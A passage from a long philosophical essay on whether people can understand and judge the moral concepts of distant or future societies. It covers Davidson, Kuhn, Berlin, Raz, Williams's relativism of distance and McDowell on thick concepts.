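The second answer also fails, because to say that a set of sentences fits all the evidence is just to say that they are true. An alien scheme would then be a language that is, in Davidson's phrase, "largely true but not translatable". But an English speaker has to use English to say when a foreign sentence is true. For example, "*Schnee ist weiss*" is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is a translation of the German. Davidson concluded that people cannot understand truth in a language apart from translating it, and so cannot make sense of this description of an alien scheme.

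Davidson's argument seems too hasty, because scholars are confident that Linear A, a script of ancient Crete, records a language, although nobody can read it. Davidson could reply that they expect it to be translatable in principle. But their reasons for calling it writing, such as repeated signs on what look like accounts, don't depend on having translated any of it.

The argument against partial failure is more relevant here, since few people think that people of another century would be wholly unintelligible. In a partial failure, an interpreter understands most of what a speaker says and wants to attribute the rest to a difference in concepts. In Davidson's example, a man watches a ketch sail past and tells his companion to look at that handsome yawl. Both are two-masted sailing boats, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. The man may have misjudged the position of the mast,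 which would be a difference of belief, or he may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch, which would be a difference of meaning.

An interpreter who starts with no knowledge of a speaker's language can observe which sentences he accepts and in what circumstances. But whether he accepts any sentence depends on both what he means and what he believes, and she knows neither. Davidson's solution was for her to assume that the speaker is mostly right, by her own standards, and to choose translations that fit that assumption. This is the principle of charity, and Davidson thought that interpreters have no choice but to follow it.

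The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) adds his later argument that what a belief is about depends on what normally causes it. An interpreter who notices that a speaker says the same words whenever a rabbit runs by takes the words to be about rabbits. If nearly all the speaker's beliefs were false, the interpreter would have nothing to connect his words with.

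So an interpreter never has to say that a speaker has different concepts, because she can always say that he shares hers and holds some odd beliefs. Davidson thought that if it makes no sense to say that conceptual schemes differ, it also makes no sense to say that everyone shares one.

### Kuhn and phlogiston

Kuhn replied in a 1983 paper, *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*. He now stressed that most words work the same way in an old theory and its successor, and that only small clusters of terms defined through one another resist translation. He called this local incommensurability and used the chemistry of phlogiston as his example.

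Eighteenth-century chemists such as Joseph Priestley held that a burning body gives off a substance called phlogiston. On this theory, a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air can absorb only so much phlogiston, and the spent air is "phlogisticated". In the 1770s Priestley collected a gas in which candles burned unusually well, and he called it "dephlogisticated air". These chemists also thought that a metal was an ore combined with phlogiston, so heating the ore with charcoal, which they considered rich in phlogiston, produced the metal. Modern chemistry reverses nearly all of this. Burning takes up oxygen, and the charcoal removes oxygen from the ore.

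The philosopher Philip Kitcher had argued that a modern reader can translate Priestley's terms case by case. "Phlogisticated air" is air without oxygen. "Dephlogisticated air" is sometimes oxygen and sometimes air with extra oxygen. "Phlogiston" usually refers to nothing, but in some passages it refers to hydrogen.

Kuhn agreed that a historian can and must work out all these references, but he denied that the result is a translation. Priestley used one word where the modern version uses several phrases and a blank, so a reader of that version would not see why his sentences belong together. For example, Priestley held that a candle burns so well in the new gas because the gas contains no phlogiston and so has room for it. If "oxygen" replaces "dephlogisticated air", the statement that candles burn well in it is still true, but the explanation is lost. Restoring the explanation requires the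 word "phlogiston", and explaining that word requires the old notions of a metal, an ore and a chemical principle.

A modern student can nonetheless learn phlogiston chemistry in a few weeks. She learns the words together, from examples, much as a child learns a first language, and she can then follow Priestley's reasoning and even predict it. Davidson had complained that Kuhn described supposedly untranslatable ideas in modern English. Kuhn answered that historians first teach their readers the old words. Learning a language is different from translating it, and a bilingual person may understand things she cannot translate.

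This answers Davidson's case against partial failure fairly well. The historian can locate the difficulty from the shared words around the cluster. She also has better evidence of a difference in concepts than one man's remark about a boat, because a whole set of words must be accepted or rejected together and no single substitution preserves the reasoning. Davidson could still say that English acquires the old words when the historian teaches them, and can then express everything Priestley said. But there can still be a conceptual gap, because such a gap depends on what people can state in the words they already have.

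Jeffrey Stout concluded in *Ethics After Babel* (1988) that people who lack another society's moral terms can add them to their own vocabulary, so no moral dispute is hopeless in principle. Quirk, in *Stout on Relativism, Liberalism, and Communitarianism*, replies that this makes adding terms sound too easy. He follows Hubert Dreyfus, who held that people come to understand another culture by sharing its know-how through long everyday contact, not by matching its beliefs to their own. Although a student of phlogiston can at least burn a candle in a jar, nobody today can gain that know-how by living in a household of the year 3500.

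### How far to trust charity

In 1982 Lukes recommended the principle of charity to anthropologists. He also recommended Richard Grandy's more lenient version, the "principle of humanity", which lets an interpreter count people as wrong when a mistake is easier to explain than their being right. By 2000 he had withdrawn both recommendations because of a dispute about Captain Cook.

Cook reached Hawaii late in 1778, during a festival for the returning god Lono. His ships went clockwise around the island, as Lono's image did in the festival procession, and the Hawaiians wrapped him in cloth, held out his arms and fed him pig. He left, came back unexpectedly to repair a mast, and died in a fight on the shore. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins held that Hawaiians took Cook for a form of Lono. Gananath Obeyesekere argued that they were too sensible to do so, since they could see that Cook spoke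 no Hawaiian and that his ships looked nothing like Lono's small canoe. He thought they had installed Cook as a chief and that Europeans had invented the story that they took him for a god.

Obeyesekere's method resembles charity, since he counts the Hawaiians right by his own standards. Lukes thinks this misled him. Hawaiian gods were invisible and came from beyond the horizon, so it was not absurd to take a foreign captain for one. When Obeyesekere repeatedly wrote "it is hard to believe that", he was substituting his own good sense for theirs. Yet Lukes doesn't accept Sahlins's slogan that different cultures have different rationalities. The Hawaiians knew that Cook was a man, and Sahlins relied on their ability to recognise people and draw inferences whenever he explained what they thought.

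The principle of charity leads us to interpret other people as agreeing with us, most strongly where we have the least evidence to correct that interpretation. It could therefore mislead anyone guessing at future morals.

Wang disputes the argument's first step, which treats a conceptual scheme as a language. Nobody supposes, he says, that all speakers of Chinese have one scheme and all speakers of English another. He thinks a scheme determines which sentences can be true or false, rather than being a set of sentences that people accept as true. Davidson pictured a change of scheme as speakers coming to call true what they used to call false. Wang thinks that in the important cases one side can't call the other's sentences true or false.

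Wang's example is a Chinese physician who says that an excess of yin in the spleen causes a painful spleen. According to Wang, a Western doctor could neither affirm nor deny this, because she has no notion of yin, and she would wonder what the point of saying it was. Wang says there is a truth-value gap between two languages when many central sentences of one are neither true nor false from the standpoint of the other. An interpreter then can't begin by assuming that such sentences are mostly true.

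Wang also rejects the assumption that different schemes must be ways of interpreting raw experience, free of all concepts. People everywhere can pick out objects, follow them through time and recognise them again, and he thinks this ordinary experience is shared widely enough for people with different higher-level schemes to interpret it differently.

Wang's medical example is not his best, since many Western doctors would call the claim about yin false because yin does not exist. His wider point is plausible for at least some norms. If the physician of 1200 had been told that a patient's consent was invalid because of a subtle misunderstanding, he would probably have wondered what the consent was for, rather than disagreed. But the shared experience Wang describes also supports Davidson, because it gives an interpreter somewhere to start. The gaps in understanding that Wang describes therefore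 look more like Kuhn's clusters than like total failures.

### Cooper and the limits of moral difference

The philosopher David Cooper applied Davidson's reasoning to morals in his paper *Moral Relativism* (1978). Suppose an explorer translates an islander's word as "morally wrong", then finds that the islanders apply it to stepping into a boat with the left foot and to piles with an odd number of yams, but never to anything that hurts, cheats or humiliates anyone. "Unlucky" would be a better translation. Cooper argued that if a people's concerns differed entirely from ours, we would have no ground for calling them moral concerns, so we must already agree about a good deal to recognise a disagreement as a moral one.

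The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) reports two replies to arguments of this kind. The first is that moral words may be more like "amusing" than "tree". If foreigners seem to have wildly false beliefs about trees, the word we translate as "tree" probably means something else. But if they laugh at things we don't find funny, we don't suspect a mistranslation. The second reply is that, although Davidson thought his argument covered values as well as facts, it may cover only the most basic values and allow large disagreements about the rest.

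The comparison with "amusing" exposes a weakness in Cooper's argument. An outsider can tell from people's laughter that they find something funny, whatever it is. She might similarly recognise a moral norm by the blame, guilt and punishment that enforce it. If the islanders wept with shame over the yams and shunned anyone who left an odd pile, "unlucky" would start to seem like the wrong word. Cooper's conclusion is secure only if a morality has to be *about* certain things, such as suffering or fair dealing.

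Even if he is right about that, he excludes much less than he may seem to. Suppose an interpreter learns 5,000 words of a language and can translate all but 40. That is more than 99 per cent of the vocabulary, which easily satisfies the principle of charity. But most of the words she can translate concern cooking, weather, kinship and the like, and the other 40 could be the ones people use to decide who has disgraced himself and what he must do about it. The Azande agreed with Evans-Pritchard about grit, incompetence and the weakness of an adulterer's excuses, but he still had to learn their ideas of witchcraft one case at a time.

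People who share general concerns may also classify actions differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Velleman's argument that different communities recognise different types of action, so they often can't disagree directly about whether an action is right. Carol Rovane goes further, suggesting that learning and teaching across two moral worlds might be impossible. Davidson's point that disagreement requires agreement doesn't apply to this kind of difference, because neither side denies what the other says.

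Davidson also considered, and dismissed, the possibility that small differences could add up to a language wholly out of reach. Suppose that English speakers can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but English speakers can't translate Plutonian. Davidson asked how we could know that the Saturnian was *translating* Plutonian. That is a fair question about planets, but generations do form such a chain, because children talk to their parents and each generation can check that it understands the one before. If moral concepts shift a little at every step, we may share very few of them with people in the distant future.

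It is hard to say how few things we would share with people in a distant future. Birth, death and sexual relations, which Winch singled out, will probably still give people something in common, since norms have to deal with them somehow. A society whose members no longer died, or who had children in some quite different way, would share less with us.

### Languages that need a different mind

Recent work on alien languages explores whether some thoughts could be impossible for even a patient learner to grasp. The Swedish philosopher Matti Eklund, who wrote *Alien Structure* (2024), gives a mild example in IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*. He cites a Borges story in which people have no nouns and say something like "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned" for "the moon rose above the river". Their language is strange, but it still uses verbs and adverbs. A truly alien language,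 in Eklund's sense, would have expressions with kinds of meaning that no human language has.

An obvious way to borrow such meanings is what Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, calls piggybacking. If angels use the word "flurg", an English speaker can stipulate that *F* refers to whatever the angels mean by it. Eklund objects that *F* would not represent the thing in the way the angels' word does. For example, if we stipulate that "A" means the same as "Socrates is wise", the letter does not show, as the sentence does, that the fact consists of an object and a property.

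Richardson answers that even "A" could show it, if the crossbar stood for Socrates and the rest of the letter for being wise. What matters is a mapping *h* that preserves the way the parts combine, so that for any parts *a* and *b*

h(a ∗ b) = h(a) ∘ h(b)

where ∗ and ∘ are the ways of combining parts in the two systems. Since speakers can stipulate such mappings, he concludes that human languages can represent anything that any language can. He admits that it might be impossible in practice to make the stipulations work.

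People might lack a certain kind of understanding. A listener understands a sentence indirectly when she knows *that* it means such and such, and directly when she hears it and simply has the thought. Richardson calls a language alien if understanding it directly takes cognitive resources that human languages don't use, or uses familiar ones in a fundamentally different way. He gives the example of a language that a listener can understand directly only by forming mental images. Eklund compares people who could merely repeat an alien language to someone who parrots questions without knowing what a question is.

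Richardson is writing about metaphysics, but his distinction also fits the physician of 1200. The physician could coin a Latin word for what his visitor means by "autonomy" and use it to report, correctly, that autonomy forbids her to operate. But he would understand the word only indirectly, and he couldn't apply it to a new case without asking her. With enough time and enough cases he could probably learn to apply it himself, because he has the same kind of mind as she does. Nobody has shown that understanding any human morality takes more than that. A moral language that did take more could come only from minds unlike ours, such as those of altered descendants or of the AI systems that Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, treats as potentially very different users of language. People today could name its norms and perhaps learn to obey them, but they would have to ask each time what the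 norms required.

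## 1958 to 1985: ranking values and judging distant societies

Someone who understands another people's morality may still be unable to say whether it is better than her own. Some values may be impossible to rank, and some societies may be so distant that there is no point in calling them right or wrong. Philosophers gave both ideas their modern form between the 1950s and the 1980s.

### Berlin on values that conflict

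In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin attacked the belief that a perfect society could fully realize all genuine values at once. He thought that liberty, equality and justice are each worth having for their own sake, and that more of one often means less of another. A government may be right to restrict the liberty of the rich in order to relieve poverty, but Berlin insisted that this is a real loss of liberty, even when the gain in justice is worth it. He also denied that anyone could settle such conflicts by ranking all values on a single scale.

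Berlin called this view pluralism and extended it to whole ways of life. On his reading, Machiavelli saw that no ruler could combine the pagan virtues that make a state strong, such as boldness and pride, with Christian humility.

Berlin denied that this made him a relativist. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), he compared relativism to one person preferring coffee and another champagne, a difference about which there is nothing more to say. But he thought that people with enough imagination could enter into the outlook of a remote society and see how someone might live by it and still be fully human, even if they continued to find it unacceptable. This is less than Hume thought a reader would need to enjoy Homer's morals, since Hume's reader would have to change his own feelings of approval and blame.

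Even so, Berlin thought there were limits. Near the end of his life he wrote that he could understand people who worshipped trees because they held the grove sacred or because trees stood for fertility. But if they worshipped trees only because trees are made of wood, and had nothing to add when he asked why, he would not know what they meant.

The example doesn't quite prove his point, because the worshippers might have a reason that they can't put into Berlin's words. The visitor to Salerno had trouble saying why a patient has the right to decide, though her rule made sense. Berlin's confidence in imagination came from studying people who wrote a great deal, and it is hard to know how well imagination would work without such writing.

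### Two careers and £1,000

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a test for whether two options lack a common measure. One of his examples is a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Suppose a woman has thought hard about both, and neither seems better to her. Law would pay £60,000 a year and music £30,000. The law firm then raises its offer by £1,000. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the raise would make law the better choice.

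1. Law at £61,000 is better than law at £60,000.
2. Law at £61,000 is still not better than music.
3. If law at £60,000 were exactly as good as music, then law at £61,000 would be better than music.
4. So law at £60,000 is not exactly as good as music.

Neither career is better, and they are not equal, so there is no common measure. The argument depends mostly on the second step, which seems true to experience. Few people agonising over such a choice would find that another £1,000 settled it. A critic can say that one career is better and the woman can't tell which. That is hard to rule out if she has tried neither, but less convincing if she has spent ten years at each and still can't say.

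Chang thinks that such options can be compared after all, because besides "better", "worse" and "equal" there is a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". In her example, Mozart was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, a bad painter she invents. She then imagines a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, leading from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. Chang argues that one small improvement in painting could not turn an artist who can be compared with Mozart into one who can't. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, even though neither was more creative and they were not exactly equal.

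John Broome defended a rival view in 1997, that "better than" is merely vague, as "bald" is. A career in law is not clearly better than one in music at a salary of £60,000, but perhaps it is at £600,000. At some salaries in between, it is neither true nor false that law is better. Raz would say that at £61,000 the claim is simply false. Chang answers that people can settle a borderline case of baldness by decree, whereas it would be a mistake to settle a choice of career that way. But some vague boundaries also matter a great deal. For example, nobody can say exactly when a child becomes mature, yet legislators have to set a voting age.

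These views differ on why the woman hesitates, but on all of them she understands both options. She and everyone she asks for advice have words for everything that matters to her in either career. The problem therefore arises within a single outlook, whose concepts they all share, as it did for the hospital ethics committee.

People can also explain themselves without a common measure. The woman can tell her mother exactly why she is stuck. If a visitor from the year 3500 said that people in her time gladly give up twenty years of life for more solitude, a listener today would know what they were choosing, even though he might be unable to say whether they choose well.

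Raz did describe one kind of case in which ranking and concepts are connected. He thought that refusing to put a price on a friend's company is part of being a friend. Someone who would give up a friendship for the right sum seems incapable of friendship, rather than merely ranking it low. Similarly, an outsider who kept asking the Salerno physician, or anyone else, how much of one value he would trade for another might have misunderstood what one of those values was.

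### The relativism that Williams rejected

The English philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) called one popular version of the view that no society should judge another "possibly the most absurd view to have been advanced even in moral philosophy". That view can seem to follow if moralities are hard to rank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), Williams thought ethical life too untidy for any systematic theory to capture, so he was not defending a rival system.

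In the *Interlude* on relativism in his first book, *Morality* (1972), Williams set out the view in three steps. The first is that "right" can only mean "right for a given society". The second is that "right for a society" means something like "useful to its survival". The third is that it is therefore wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another. But this "wrong" is meant to hold for everyone, and the first step rules out using the word that way.

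Williams thought people missed this because they slid between similar sentences. They begin by saying that human sacrifice was "right for" the Ashanti of West Africa. This turns into the claim that human sacrifice was right among the Ashanti, and then into the claim that outsiders had no business interfering. All a consistent relativist can say is that it was useful to the outsiders' own society to leave the Ashanti alone. That isn't what anyone meant, and it may well be false. (Williams allowed that the muddle may have done some good, since it was popular with liberal British administrators in West Africa.)

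Talk of a society's survival also causes trouble. If a society is defined as a group with certain values, it can't survive without them by definition, but if it is a number of people and their descendants, they can often lose their values and live. Williams remarked that some Welsh nationalists suggest that forgetting Welsh would be literally lethal.

Williams also asked what people should do when they meet a practice that horrifies them. Bernal Díaz, who went to Mexico with Cortés, wrote that the soldiers were appalled by the Aztecs' sacrificial temples, though they were not delicate men. Williams thought it absurd to call this reaction parochial, and took it as a sign that they saw the Aztecs as human beings. The Spaniards may have had no right to be in Mexico, but that doesn't settle what they should have done once there, just as a burglar who finds the householder trying to murder somebody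 isn't obliged to stand aside because he is trespassing. To say they had no right to be there is also to make a moral judgement meant to hold for everyone.

Williams was not recommending conquest, and he said that interventions have often been more brutal than the practices they were meant to stop. His argument shows that a society needs moral reasons for tolerance and can't deduce it from the fact that moralities differ, but it leaves open whether a society should be tolerant.

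### Real and notional confrontations

Williams nevertheless thought that relativists were partly right. He first argued this in a 1974 paper, reprinted as *The truth in relativism* (1981), where he limited his claim to ethics. He developed the claim in chapter 9 of *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985).

Williams begins with two outlooks that exclude each other, meaning that nobody could live by both. An outlook is a "real option" for a group if the group already holds it or could go over to it. Porto Macedo (2020), in *Is Bernard Williams' Distance Relativism Really Defeated by Heidi Hurd's Attack*, reports that in the 1974 version the group must be able to live within the outlook without losing its hold on reality, and must be able to justify the move rationally. A confrontation between two outlooks is real if both are real options for some group. It is notional if people know about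 both outlooks but at least one is not a real option for them.

The life of a medieval samurai is not a real option for anyone now. Williams thought that a group of enthusiasts could not reproduce it, and that re-enacting it on a large scale in an industrial society would require a vast illusion. Members of a traditional society may be able to take up some version of modern life, although modern people can't take up theirs. Modern people know too much about how societies work, and have questioned them too much, to return to a hierarchy whose appeal was that nobody questioned it.

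According to Williams's "relativism of distance", words such as "right" and "wrong" have a point only in real confrontations, when two groups have to decide how to live, or how to live with each other. Calling a way of life wrong is then part of the decision. Nobody today has to decide whether to become a samurai, so calling that way of life wrong is not part of any such decision. Williams wrote in the 1974 paper, quoted by Porto Macedo, that appraisal at such a distance lacks "the relation to our concerns which alone gives any point or substance to appraisal".

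Unlike the relativism of the three steps, this view does not make anything "true for" one society and false for another, or give anyone a duty to approve. It also applies only to fairly large systems of belief and practice, taken as a whole. Williams thought that people can still call a long-dead individual brave or cruel, though they often do so by considering him apart from the society he lived in.

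A confrontation can be real even when the two sides have different concepts. People who reject human sacrifice describe the ritual differently from those who practise it. But Williams thinks their horror is not a misunderstanding, because whatever else the ritual is, it is the deliberate killing of a captive. The physician of 1200 could likewise object to a doctor who let a patient die, even without understanding the doctor's reasons.

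### Why science is supposed to be different

Nobody today could live as a convinced believer in phlogiston, so that theory is not a real option either. Yet Williams thinks we can call it false at any distance. He therefore needs to explain why distance matters when we judge ethical views but not when we judge chemical theories.

He explains that scientists might one day converge on an account of the world because that is how the world is. Investigators quite unlike human beings could reach the same account, which he calls the "absolute conception" of the world. People might also converge on a morality, but the best explanation would have to include their society and the concepts they were raised with, rather than their all having detected the same moral facts.

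The American philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked this contrast repeatedly. In *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World* (1992), he argued that physics can predict which marks and noises people will make but can't explain how those marks and noises describe anything. He concluded that if everything outside physics belongs to some local point of view, so does the statement that physics describes the world as it is. Williams replied in a lecture published in 2000, and Putnam answered him in *Reply to Bernard Williams' 'Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline'* (2001).

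Putnam also raises objections that don't depend on the nature of physics. One concerns the Aztecs, who believed that the gods would be angry if human sacrifices stopped. On Williams's view, we can say that this belief was false, but not that the Aztec way of life was wrong. Putnam asks how Williams can allow the first judgement but not the second, when the belief and the killing depended on each other.

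Williams has a fair answer to this. Medieval physicians had false beliefs about how hearing the truth affects dying patients. Those beliefs explain much of their lying, but they don't show what someone who held them should have done. Similarly, someone can say that the Aztecs were wrong about the gods without saying how people with their beliefs should have lived. But Putnam is right that a critic need not accept or reject a culture as a whole. His example is an atheist who admires the Amish for their helpfulness and simplicity while rejecting their religion. If she can admire part of a way of life that she could not adopt, it is hard to see why she can't also condemn part of one.

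Putnam also charges Williams with a contradiction. Williams holds that people in a distant society can know, for example, that a certain woman is chaste, although outsiders who don't share the concept can't make that judgement. What people know must be true, yet Williams also holds that the question of truth doesn't arise in a notional confrontation. One might reply that each such judgement is true, and that only the question of whether chastity is a virtue doesn't arise. Putnam answers that outsiders often reject the judgements themselves. If told that a woman had been unchaste because she was alone in an office with her employer, most people would deny it rather than agree and add that chastity doesn't matter.

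### Outrage at what nobody could adopt

Limiting judgement to real options may seem to excuse the worst societies. Heidi Hurd objected in *Moral Combat* (1999) that this limit allows people to appraise only what they already more or less approve of. As Porto Macedo summarises the complaint, Williams would forbid us to condemn outrageous practices precisely because they outrage us. Putnam similarly argued that the confrontation between the Nazis and the Jews would not be real by Williams's definition, because neither could have adopted the other's outlook.

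Both objections read "real option" too narrowly. An outlook can be a real option even for people who detest it, if they could live by it in their circumstances. Nazism was a real option for millions of Germans in 1930. Williams's definition also requires only that both outlooks be real options for some group, which need not be the victims.

The definition still fits badly with his claim that all confrontations between present-day cultures are real, since there are surely living cultures that most Londoners could not join. Heysse (2010), in *Bernard Williams on the History of Ethical Views and Practices*, suggests that such confrontations are real instead because both sides have to live on the same shrinking planet.

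The British philosopher Miranda Fricker agrees that the possibility of conversion contributes very little to the argument. Her lecture *A Humanistic Discipline* (2020) focuses instead on the purpose of moral appraisal. People work out how to live partly through real or imagined conversations with others, which may change their values. Cultures that exist at the same time are already in such a conversation, since each has to decide how to deal with the other. Some past societies are too remote even for an imagined conversation, so appraising them would be pointless.

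Fricker's version explains why time matters more than space. But it makes distance depend on how much people can learn from a society, and Williams learned a great deal from the ancient Greeks. He argued that their idea of shame was as complex as modern guilt, because an ancient Greek could feel shame with nobody watching. Fricker considers learning from the past in this way better than grading it, though this kind of learning also seems rather like a conversation.

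### Blame and injustice

In 2010 Fricker argued that the relativism of distance was unconvincing and perhaps incoherent, and proposed a relativism of blame instead. On this view, if someone did wrong because he lived by the moral thinking of his day, later people can call his act wrong but should not blame him for it.

This seems right about the physician of Salerno. We can think he wronged the dying patients he lied to without blaming him for it. Fricker thought disappointment might be a fitting response to people who were in a position to see further than their contemporaries. Thomas Percival is perhaps an example, because his friend Gisborne had made the case for honesty to him.

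Gray (2024), in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, defends Williams against Fricker by reinterpreting what Williams meant by an "outlook". On Gray's account, a relativist about distance freely judges her contemporaries and the recent past but withholds judgment on more distant societies. This is hard to do with slavery, since few people think that the enslavement of miners in ancient Athens has stopped being unjust because nobody now could live as an Athenian.

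Williams came to agree, at least in part. In a note to the 1985 book, he withdrew the unqualified claim of 1974 and treated justice as a special case. Modern tests of justice, such as equal rights, may seem out of place in a medieval hierarchy. But medieval people had their own conceptions of justice, from which the modern ones descend, and the word has related meanings in both uses. People can also call a whole society unjust without asking who was to blame.

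He gave another reason for keeping the question open. Past societies explained why some people should rule others, and we can fairly ask whether the ruled accepted the explanation only because of the power it was supposed to justify. If masters teach their slaves that nature made them slaves, and beat anyone who doubts it, the resulting agreement is no evidence in slavery's favour.

In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), Williams argued that most Greeks did not believe slavery was just. They saw being enslaved as a disaster that could happen to anyone, but thought their way of life depended on slaves, so they hardly considered whether slavery was just. Aristotle's attempt to prove that some people are slaves by nature was unusual. A modern critic of Greek slavery can therefore appeal to the Greeks' own concept of justice, which they had stopped applying to slavery.

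This exception for justice leaves little of Williams's relativism of distance, because most criticism of the past is that it was unjust. He can still hold that it is pointless to ask whether a Bronze Age chief lived by the right ideal of honour.

### Judging societies that do not exist yet

Williams ends his chapter by calling future societies a unique case. People now are in a purely notional confrontation with the values of a distant future, but they have some responsibility for those values because what they think can change the future, though not the past. They can try to seal their own values into later generations or refuse to try.

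He thinks they should refuse. To fix the values of future people with a clear conscience, he argues, we would need to be convinced that our own values were objective as well as being confident in them, and he considers that conviction a mistake. If new developments gave people more influence over remote generations, they would do better not to use it. (Later writers call the result he feared value lock-in, a state in which one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time and can no longer be revised.)

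Williams would leave future people the means to live adequately, along with our knowledge and the habits of free inquiry needed to use it. Parents may pass on more than this to their children, since wanting to do so is part of having values. He values free inquiry partly because agreement counts for little when people have been forced into it. If Martians threatened to destroy the Earth unless everyone adopted a certain way of life, everyone might adopt it within a couple of generations. Their agreement would not count in favour of the new way of life unless people could go on living it, stably and knowingly, after the threat had gone.

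However, a future we help to bring about is probably never merely notional. Nobody alive can adopt the outlook of the year 3500, so it is not a real option by Williams's definition. But if morals change a little with each generation, each generation's outlook is a real option for the one before it. Each generation has to decide what to teach and what to forbid, and its decisions shape every later outlook. Williams says that what matters most is whether people have to settle how one group or another is going to live, and anyone drafting a constitution has to settle that.

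A better line separates what people can foresee from what they can't. The church lawyers who redefined *ius naturale* had no idea they were helping to bring about a world with patients' rights, so they had nothing to approve or condemn. But if someone can see that a law would make slavery easier to revive, calling the resulting society unjust is part of deciding how to vote.

Williams compares holding back from influencing the future with holding back from judging the past, but the second is much easier. A historian can decline to say whether the samurai were right, while a generation has to bring up its children somehow and so can't avoid influencing its successors. Williams admits that even free inquiry favours some forms of life over others. Passing it on means preferring a future that has it, which looks like a judgement on futures that don't. He could reply that we are only acting on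 our own values, not judging anyone else's. That distinction is fair, but someone who fixes her values permanently for later generations could say the same.

His claim about objectivity also seems too strong. People can try to prevent slavery's return out of concern for those who would be enslaved, whether or not they think ethics is objective. If injustice in past societies is an exception to the relativism of distance, injustice in future societies should be one too.

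The better argument for his advice is that confident people have often been wrong. If the physicians of Salerno could have made medical ethics permanent, they might well have included the rule that a doctor should promise recovery to the dying. They had reasons for the rule and would have thought they were protecting future patients. A ban on slavery looks much safer to make permanent, but the physicians would have said that their rule was safe too.

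## 1981 to 2017: whether an outsider can learn another society's moral words

To judge a distant society, someone first has to know what its people mean by words such as "honourable" and "chaste". These words express thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once, and an outsider who cares nothing for honour may not be able to learn which acts are honourable. In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), the philosopher John McDowell argued that she probably can't if she only records the acts people call honourable and looks for what they have in common.

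### McDowell's argument

Suppose an observer in a village writes down four acts that the villagers call honourable:

1. A man repays a debt that his creditor had forgotten.
2. A woman refuses a reward for returning a lost goat.
3. A host gives a guest the only bed and sleeps on the floor.
4. A widow sells her jewellery to pay her late husband's gambling debts.

The observer finds a rule that covers them all. An act is honourable if someone gives up something valuable that nobody could have forced them to give up. Then a poor man brings his rich neighbour a goat to settle a debt, and the rich man tells him in front of everyone to keep it. By her rule this is honourable, but the villagers think it's disgraceful, because the rich man has treated his neighbour as a beggar.

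So she adds an exception for debts that the debtor is trying to pay. A month later a man's house burns down, and when he comes with his next payment, his creditor insists that their fathers settled the debt years ago. Everyone knows this is untrue but calls it honourable, so she has to qualify her exception.

A villager would have expected both verdicts, because the villagers care about people being able to face one another as equals. The observer could make that her rule instead. But she would find this rule only by asking what the villagers cared about, and she would still need their sense of honour to judge what counts as facing someone as an equal.

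McDowell accepts that two acts can't differ in honour unless they also differ in some other way. But honourable acts may still share no feature that someone could pick out without the idea of honour. Philosophers call a concept "shapeless" when the things it applies to form no pattern that plain description can capture. If honour is shapeless, the observer may have no way to tell whether a new act is honourable, however long her list.

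In a passage quoted by Koons (2001) in *Emotions and Incommensurable Moral Concepts*, McDowell says that an outsider need not admire what the villagers admire. He doubts, however, that an outsider could predict how the villagers use a moral word "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration".

Familiar concepts seem to behave the same way. Kirchin's *Thick Evaluation* (2017) gives the example of a child who desperately wants chocolate. Refusing her may be cruel, but it may be kind if the chocolate could rot her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, it may be kinder to give her some despite that risk. If nothing else will stop her crying, it may even be kind to give her more than is fair to the other children.

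Kirchin thinks that such examples prove less than McDowell's followers suppose. If there were only 20,005 ways of being kind, an observer could in principle list them all. The argument therefore works only if there are endlessly many ways, and the only support for that is a few examples involving chocolate and a prior hunch that description can't capture kindness. People with the opposite hunch can point out that scientists have often found order in things that looked hopelessly varied.

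Kirchin replaces it with a more modest argument. Even if the observer's list were complete, she could never know that it was, so she should have little confidence in it. But most people use "kind" with confidence, which suggests that they aren't relying on such a list. This argument isn't decisive either, because people can follow a pattern without being able to state it. Most English speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, though few could say which rule it breaks.

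### A description plus an attitude

McDowell's opponents were mostly non-cognitivists, who hold that moral judgements express attitudes or commands rather than beliefs. Two of them, C. L. Stevenson and R. M. Hare, analysed a thick concept as a description combined with an attitude. According to *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument*, they thought that applying such a word to something means roughly that it has the descriptive qualities A, B and C, and that the speaker approves or disapproves of it because of them. On this view, an outsider can learn the description without adopting the attitude.

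This analysis works well for ethnic slurs. Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, give the example of "Kraut", which means "German" and adds contempt for Germans. Anyone can learn whom the word applies to without sharing the contempt.

Simon Blackburn, another non-cognitivist, thought that the two-part account also makes moral criticism easier. If men call women "cute", a critic can separate the dress and behaviour they are describing from their attitude towards them, and then attack the attitude. Kirchin answers that the critic still has to say why the attitude is wrong, probably by pointing to the harm it does, and McDowell's followers can point to that harm too.

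The analysis works less well for "cruel", because the obvious description, "causes deep suffering", doesn't match how the word is used. Hilary Putnam pointed out that surgeons caused great pain before there were anaesthetics but were not normally cruel. He also imagined someone who debauches a gifted young person to stop him fulfilling his talent, which may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels any obvious pain.

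Elstein and Hurka concede that nobody can tell what falls under the important thick concepts without making some evaluations, and that this is a persuasive objection to the analyses by Stevenson, Hare and Blackburn. But they think a better analysis can still reduce thick concepts to a combination of description and thin concepts such as good and wrong.

One way to do this is to leave the description partly blank. On their analysis, "this distribution is just" means something like "this distribution is good, and it has some properties, as a distribution, that make any distribution good". The analysis doesn't specify the properties, so an egalitarian who thinks the relevant property is equality and someone who thinks it is reward according to merit can disagree about justice while using the same concept. Neither can call helping a stranger just in this sense, because it isn't a distribution.

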